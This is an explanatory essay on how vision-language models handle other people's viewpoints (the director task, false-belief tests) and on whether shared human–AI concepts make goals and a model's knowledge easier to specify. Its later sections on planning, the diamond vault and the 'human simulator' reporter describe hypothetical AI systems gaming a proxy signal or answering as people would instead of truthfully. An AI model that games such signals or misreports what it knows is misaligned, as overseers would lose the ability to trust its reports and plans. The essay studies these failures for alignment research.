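| Model | Which blocks can the director see? | Which block should move? | The same, after being asked what the director sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
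| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Across all nine models, 78% of the answers to the second question named the hidden block. Adults also make this mistake, but in one study they reached for the hidden object only 24% of the time, and six-year-olds did so 52% of the time. The seven models that took a version without the partition each got at least 11 of 12 right, so they could find the largest block in a picture. Most of the models seem to have identified what the director saw but failed to use that information.

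*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, published by Guo, Ren and colleagues in October 2026, casts doubt on that reading. They used 160 similar scenes, asked each question five times, and varied one part of the prompt at a time. When they asked only which block the model would move, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When they first asked which blocks the director could see, the kind of question that had helped in Zhang's experiment, all six models chose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points.

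Both studies tested GPT-5.5. It chose the hidden block in 10 of 12 scenes in one study, but almost never in the other unless the researchers asked the extra question. Zhang's models answered without reasoning first, while Guo's reasoned at medium effort, and the pictures and prompts also differed. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences affects the result.

Guo and colleagues think that, because of the extra question, a model that has already dealt with the director's view interprets "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. Qwen3.8-27B, whose reasoning they could read, chose the hidden block in 334 replies after the extra question. In 318 of those replies, its reasoning treated the block as one the director couldn't see. Changing the request to "which number does the director want you to move?" made the GPT models choose the hidden block much less often.

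After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones, the six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 8% of replies. They still made other mistakes, mostly choosing the visible block with the largest *number* painted on it. The strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even without the added sentence.

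A wrong move in this task is weak evidence that a model can't use another person's view, and a correct move may depend on the wording. Guo and colleagues recommend comparing results with and without the extra question, which takes little extra work and would improve most tests of this kind.

### Beliefs in words and in pictures

Knowing which objects a person can see is easier than working out how those objects look from where she stands. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the steps separately. The 24 models it tested recognised that another person's view differed from their own 90% of the time. They scored 26%, near chance, when they only had to rotate a shape mentally, a weakness that fits the LEVANTE-bench results. They scored 10% when they had to work out the other person's view. Guessing should also have given about 26% on that task, so the models must have favoured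 a wrong answer, most likely their own view.

Understanding a person's actions also requires tracking her beliefs, because she may act on something she saw earlier that is no longer true. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) describes a test with 600 questions about videos and text. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, did very well on it when a person's belief was true but failed systematically when the belief was false. A model that ignored beliefs and reported where things really were would produce the same pattern.

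Tests in text alone are easier to pass for the wrong reasons. In a typical story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model is asked where Sally will look for it. The writer has already picked out the two agents, the object and the one fact that matters, Sally's absence. The story also resembles many others in which the answer is "the basket". In a video, a model has to detect that Sally is facing the other way, or that a door blocks her view, and use this later to predict where she will look. If the written story were changed so that Sally watches through a window, a model that had learned only the usual ending would still answer "the basket".

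A model can also rely on text in a test that includes pictures. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) put 16 models in simulated social tasks where they had to communicate partly through nonverbal signals. The behaviour of one small model, MiniCPM-8B, barely changed when the researchers altered or removed its visual input, so it must have relied mostly on language. Another, InternVL-8B, produced better signals without the pictures.

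### An assistant in the kitchen

Suppose a household robot is helping a woman cook. She walks around a chair towards the counter and holds out her hand. A robot with a concept of goals would infer that the chair was in her way and that she wants something on the counter. A robot that had learned only paths might expect her to walk the same curve even after someone had moved the chair. A robot that behaved like the BIB networks would hand her whatever was closest. This would often be right, since people tend to keep what they need within reach, so she might not notice the habit until the robot handed her the wrong bottle because it was closest.

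She then asks for "the big pan". The biggest pan is in a cupboard, out of her sight, and a smaller one is on the shelf in front of her. In the Director Task, the right answer would be the pan on the shelf. In her own kitchen, she may well mean the one in the cupboard, because she put it there. Guo and colleagues note that people can refer to things outside their current view, so adding their sentence to the robot's instructions would sometimes make it fetch the wrong pan. The robot needs a record of what she has seen and what has changed since, including things that are now out of sight. If her son moved the big pan to the dishwasher while she was out, the robot should predict that she will go to the cupboard and tell her where the pan is before she gets there.

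## Whether shared concepts make goals and a model's knowledge easier to specify

The woman who asks a robot for the big pan doesn't define "pan", because she expects the robot to have a concept that corresponds to hers. Some AI safety researchers hope that this works more generally. If models share our concepts, we could use those concepts to give them goals and to ask them what they know. The argument needs four premises. For the concept "the toy is in the box", they are:

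1. The model has an internal state that tracks whether the toy is in the box in ordinary cases.
2. The state keeps tracking this in new situations, including when the system searches for plans that lead to that state.
3. People can find the state.
4. A goal or question tied to the state means what people mean by "the toy is in the box".

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. John Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, is fairly confident of the first premise but not of the conclusion. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he estimated about a 10% chance that AI would turn out aligned if deep learning continued on its current path. In a later passage, which a commenter quotes under *The Plan 2025 Update*, he says he expects the convergence of concepts to "basically work".

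### The bakery behind the unlocked building

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone wants from what she does. A program considers goals she might have, calculates how a person with each goal would act, and favours the goals that best fit her behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this goes wrong when the program assumes that her representation of the situation matches its own.

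In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building into a courtyard, but she doesn't realise she can do this, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a *construal*. Their program infers the construal T̃ together with the rewards R from the observed path ζ:

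P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

The standard method infers only R and assumes that the person plans with the true layout, T.

Suppose Alice makes three trips in different neighbourhoods. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is behind an unlocked building and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that people choose their favourite 90% of the time when both places seem reachable, and that when only one seems reachable, they go to that one. The calculation below treats the four possible explanations as equally likely at the start.

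| Alice prefers | Does she know about unlocked buildings? | Probability of her three trips | Probability of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 83% |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9% |

The standard program uses only the first two rows, so it gives fast food a probability of 0.081 / 0.090, or 90%. The program that uses all four rows gives the bakery about 83%.

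Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some blocks had passable squares called notches. A simulated walker didn't notice the notches, so she reached her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. The standard program confidently identified the wrong goal as her favourite, while the other program identified the right one.

They then showed 100 people replays of four walkers and asked whether each walker had noticed the notches and which goal she preferred. In three cases, 98% or 99% of people identified the preferred goal, and in the difficult case 70% did. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the new program's and 0.76 with the standard program's, but each correlation is based on only four data points. They had told participants in the instructions that walkers might overlook the notches and would always go to their favourite goal if they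 thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's construal once they have been told that the person might overlook something.

There is also a mathematical limit on how much worse the standard program's plans can be on the true task:

gap ≤ γ |R|ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the weight of future rewards, |R|ₘₐₓ is the largest reward, and the last term measures how much the construal differs from the true layout. The limit rises steeply with γ, but it is of little use for a maze. If γ is 0.9, the largest reward is 1 and the walker mistakes a notch for a wall (a difference of 2), the limit is 180. But any plan's total reward must lie between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

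Alice's problem is closer to a missing fact than to an ontology mismatch, since she knows what an unlocked building is and a sign on the door would be enough to correct her mistake. The program had to represent her less accurate picture of the streets as well as its own accurate one, and it could do this because the researchers had written both into it. They acknowledge that a real setting would have countless more features.

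Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, conclude that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one. An adult and this child may both want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair. But because the adult understands how the child judges amounts, she can use two identical glasses instead of waiting until the child understands volume. So it may be enough if one side can translate the other's concepts.

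### Do good learners arrive at the same concepts?

Translation is easier if the model already has a counterpart to the human concept. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect one. To predict where a thrown ball will land, you need its position, velocity and spin, but not the motion of each atom. Wentworth proposes that most physical systems have a short summary like this, which contains the information that matters far from the system, and that human concepts are such summaries. He also proposes that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries.

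Models trained separately on text and on pictures provide some evidence for this. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used about 70% of their concepts to fit a rotation from a vision model's embeddings to a language model's, then applied it to the rest. With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of 79,059, for 64% of the new concepts, compared with less than 1% for the baselines. The right word was the nearest for about one in twenty. The best vision model had been trained to classify pictures into named categories, which may have helped, and models trained without labels did less well.

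Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2024. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on one shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. To test it, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Better language models had more matches with vision models.

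Several papers from 2026 narrow this claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with a network's width even if the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is likely to be higher by chance. They measured both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption. After correcting for these effects, they found that the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that sharing neighbours is one of the weaker forms of agreement, while the hypothesis claims the strongest.

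Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that a vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours among the 1,024 Wikipedia items, where chance would give about 0.1. Among 15 million items, they shared an average of 0.08. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a huge one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed much better as the collection grew, so the drop isn't just a product of the measure.

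Researchers disagree about whether language models still agree more with vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues if the captions are good enough. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones. They also used 1,024 pictures at a time, so both results could be right. Newer models may agree better with vision models on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

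This is decent support for premise 1 for concepts like "car" or "dog", but weaker support for telling apart individual objects of the same kind, which a robot needs to do if it has to bring back a particular toy. Most of these studies also compare models with other models, which may share traits that people don't have.

### Concepts that people lack

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons why AI systems might instead learn concepts unlike ours. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and ours may reflect human needs and human brains. Other concepts may work better for a system's tasks. And if the world is fundamentally unlike our picture of it, a system's concepts may move further from ours as it improves. According to the essay, alien concepts will probably appear mainly in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, and in specialised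 areas. "Pawn", for example, is a useful concept only to someone who plays chess. The essay argues that an advanced system is unlikely to replace "dog", because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky expects AI ontologies to be fundamentally alien "at least in the places which matter".

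Premise 1 could hold even if a model has many alien concepts, because it requires only that the model has ours too. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that our concepts are useful from the claim that they are the only natural ones. If our concepts are useful but not the only natural ones, a capable system may have them among many others, and people would have to search through more candidates to find ours.

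The theorem about natural latents is of limited use here because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents already make the same predictions. A person and a capable AI probably agree about what happens to a cup on a table, but they won't agree about the results of a new chemistry experiment, where people would most want a translation.

### New situations and the search for plans

A state can track a concept well in ordinary cases by tracking something that usually goes with it. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. The video predictor that expected a coin in hands that no longer held one had the same problem.

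More varied experience should help, because snow predicts little else about wolves, whereas the presence of a wolf also predicts howling, tracks and dead sheep. If the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, a learner that has to predict all of these should learn the concept of a wolf rather than rely on snow.

But even rare errors matter when a planner compares many plans. Suppose it compares 10,000 plans for getting a toy into a box. Five would work, but the state meant to track success also wrongly marks one in every 1,000 of the others as successful. About ten failures then look like successes, so two thirds of the plans that seem to work don't. If those failures hide the toy under the box, and that is easier than putting it inside, the planner will prefer them.

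Developers could require two separately trained detectors to agree. If each accepts one failed plan in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both would accept only one in a million. However, people probably labelled the training data for both, so a trick that fools people could fool both detectors. Developers could also reject any plan that leads to situations unlike the training data, but this would exclude the unfamiliar plans that might make a capable planner valuable.

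### Evidence from inside the model

Even if the right state exists, behavioural tests can't show that a model's answers come from it, because a human simulator, which answers as a person would, passes every test to which people know the answer. Evidence from inside the model could be more informative. Suppose researchers can separately change two of a predictor's internal states, one for whether the diamond is in the vault and one for what the camera will show. At first, both indicate that the diamond is there.

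| Change | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is gone, but the picture stays the same | Changes its answer to "no" | Still answers "yes" |
| The picture shows an empty pedestal, but the diamond is still there | Still answers "yes" | Changes its answer to "no" |

This test seems to require that people have already found the model's internal state for the diamond. They could look for it by staging fakes, such as swapping the diamond for a perfect copy. The video would look the same, but they would know which cases were fake and could search for a difference inside the model between those and the real ones. They would then need to try a different kind of fake, not used in the search, because they might have found only a state for "someone opened the display case".

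A good result would rule out a simulator of an ordinary viewer, but not a simulator of a viewer who knows all the tricks the researchers staged. A bad result would also be hard to interpret, because the network might use the information in a form that the researchers didn't change. The test works only if the predictor represents the diamond separately from the picture, which nobody has shown for a large video model.

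### Would automatic identification prove too much?

Staging fakes for every concept would take a very long time, so researchers would like a program that finds the right states from people's answers to easy questions. An argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, holds that a program of this kind with strong guarantees could do suspiciously much. The program receives a predictor and correct answers for an "easy set" of cases that people can judge perfectly. It must then produce a reporter that

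- never says "yes" when the true answer is "no"
- says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Suppose the diamond is safe in 1,000 possible cases and people can recognise 600 of them. The first reporter correctly says "yes" in at least one case beyond those 600. Since it is never wrong when it says "yes", people can add that case to the easy set without checking it. They then train a new predictor, run the program again with 601 recognised cases, and get at least 602. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can continue until it covers all 1,000.

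But some of those cases may be very strange. A surgical robot might, for example, turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as before. To know that mirroring matters for "the dog is healthy" but not for "the diamond is in the vault", a program seems to need to know what people value about dogs and diamonds, yet it has received only answers to easy factual questions. The argument's conclusion is that a program with both guarantees probably can't exist if it learns from a finite, narrow set of cases. The argument is not a formal proof, and it doesn't rule out that people could find concepts by studying a network piece by piece.

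Critics replied that the argument begins with cases where the question has a clear answer but ends with cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. If the unclear cases count from the start, then assuming that the program always succeeds already assumes the supposedly surprising knowledge of human values. Another reply was that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could then stick to plans in which the diamond is clearly safe.

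The defenders answered that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value. This seems right about the dog, since a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't have seen any ambiguity. But some extensions are safe without such knowledge, such as whatever follows logically from the easy answers, so the process might stop at a modest size.

The argument also depends heavily on the guarantee that "yes" is never wrong. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a false case, the chance of completing 400 rounds without an error would be about 2%. A reliable but imperfect method could therefore be useful for a few steps beyond the easy set without producing an all-knowing reporter. So for premise 3, we might find a state that works somewhat beyond the cases people can check, but we shouldn't expect a guarantee for every case.

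### What a goal tied to the state would mean

Suppose people have found the state that tracks the diamond and want to use it as a goal. A commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* observes that people can plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans are not much worse than their usual ones. If an AI's planning is similarly separate from its goals, developers might be able to change those goals. Another commenter objects that values are spread messily across a whole mind, so a small edit is unlikely to give it a precise new goal that lasts as the mind develops. This objection is stronger for a permanent goal such as "serve human values" than for a short, well-defined task.

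How developers connect the goal to the model's internal state also matters. In one possible plan, a robber takes the diamond and tapes a photograph over the lens. A good predictor represents the diamond as gone, and it may also predict that the photograph will later fool the system. The planner will reject this plan if it judges the predicted future by its present concept, but accept it if it tries to maximise what its own state will indicate later. The same internal state can therefore give two different goals, and people meant only the first.

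Even a correctly connected state may not mean what the human concept means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between representations doesn't establish what they are about, and that researchers must also study their role in the whole system. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs similarly but differed in the processing that led to their answers. Two robots might likewise both group boxes with baskets and drawers, although only one predicts that a toy will move with its box. The instruction "Keep the toy in the box" would be safe only for that robot.

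The state doesn't have to be as reliable for answering a question as for specifying a goal, because no planner is searching for ways to make the answer "yes". This advantage shrinks if people ask about thousands of plans and carry out the one with the best answer, because they are then doing the planner's search themselves.

### From balls to consent

People care more about harm and consent than about balls, and they would like to give AI systems rules about them. Suppose a care robot may give a patient an injection only if she consents, and she nods. Whether she has consented depends on whether she understood what the injection was for, felt free to refuse, and has since changed her mind. The nod may look the same whatever the answers are, so, as with the diamond, the theorem about natural latents doesn't guarantee a translation.

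Tests are also harder to build for consent than for a ball's position. Researchers know where a ball is because they put it there, but for consent they have to rely on people's judgement, and people disagree. Rane and colleagues give "love" and "democracy" as examples of concepts where even two humans may not mean the same thing. A commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* suspects that "love" and "humor" depend on the kind of mind one has, in which case an AI might not form them naturally. Consent also resembles "pawn" in that people partly define it by rules. An internal state that tracked the legal age of consent would have to change when the law did.

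Consent still depends partly on simpler concepts. A robot that can't track what a patient has seen will misjudge what she knows. To decide whether she would have refused if somebody had explained the risks, it also needs to reason about something that didn't happen. The director task and the counterfactual questions about video therefore test parts of the concept of consent. A robot probably needs to pass them before it can be trusted to judge consent with real patients, though it may pass and still mistake a frightened nod for agreement.

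Language models might learn about consent without these steps, since people have written a great deal about it. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023), from the safety research organisation FAR AI, looked for directions in language models' embeddings that contain enough information about human wellbeing to classify examples. A search like this can support premise 1 for written descriptions. But a robot would have to notice for itself that a patient was afraid to refuse, whereas the writer of a description that mentions this fear has already noticed it.

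*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that people decide which things exist and matter, and that the machine infer what happens to those things. A hospital could define consent as a signed form, an explanation from a nurse and a chance to withdraw, and the robot would check that each had taken place. This turns much of the problem into tracking events, which is closer to tracking a ball. But the robot would then go ahead even if the nurse had explained the injection in a language the patient barely speaks.
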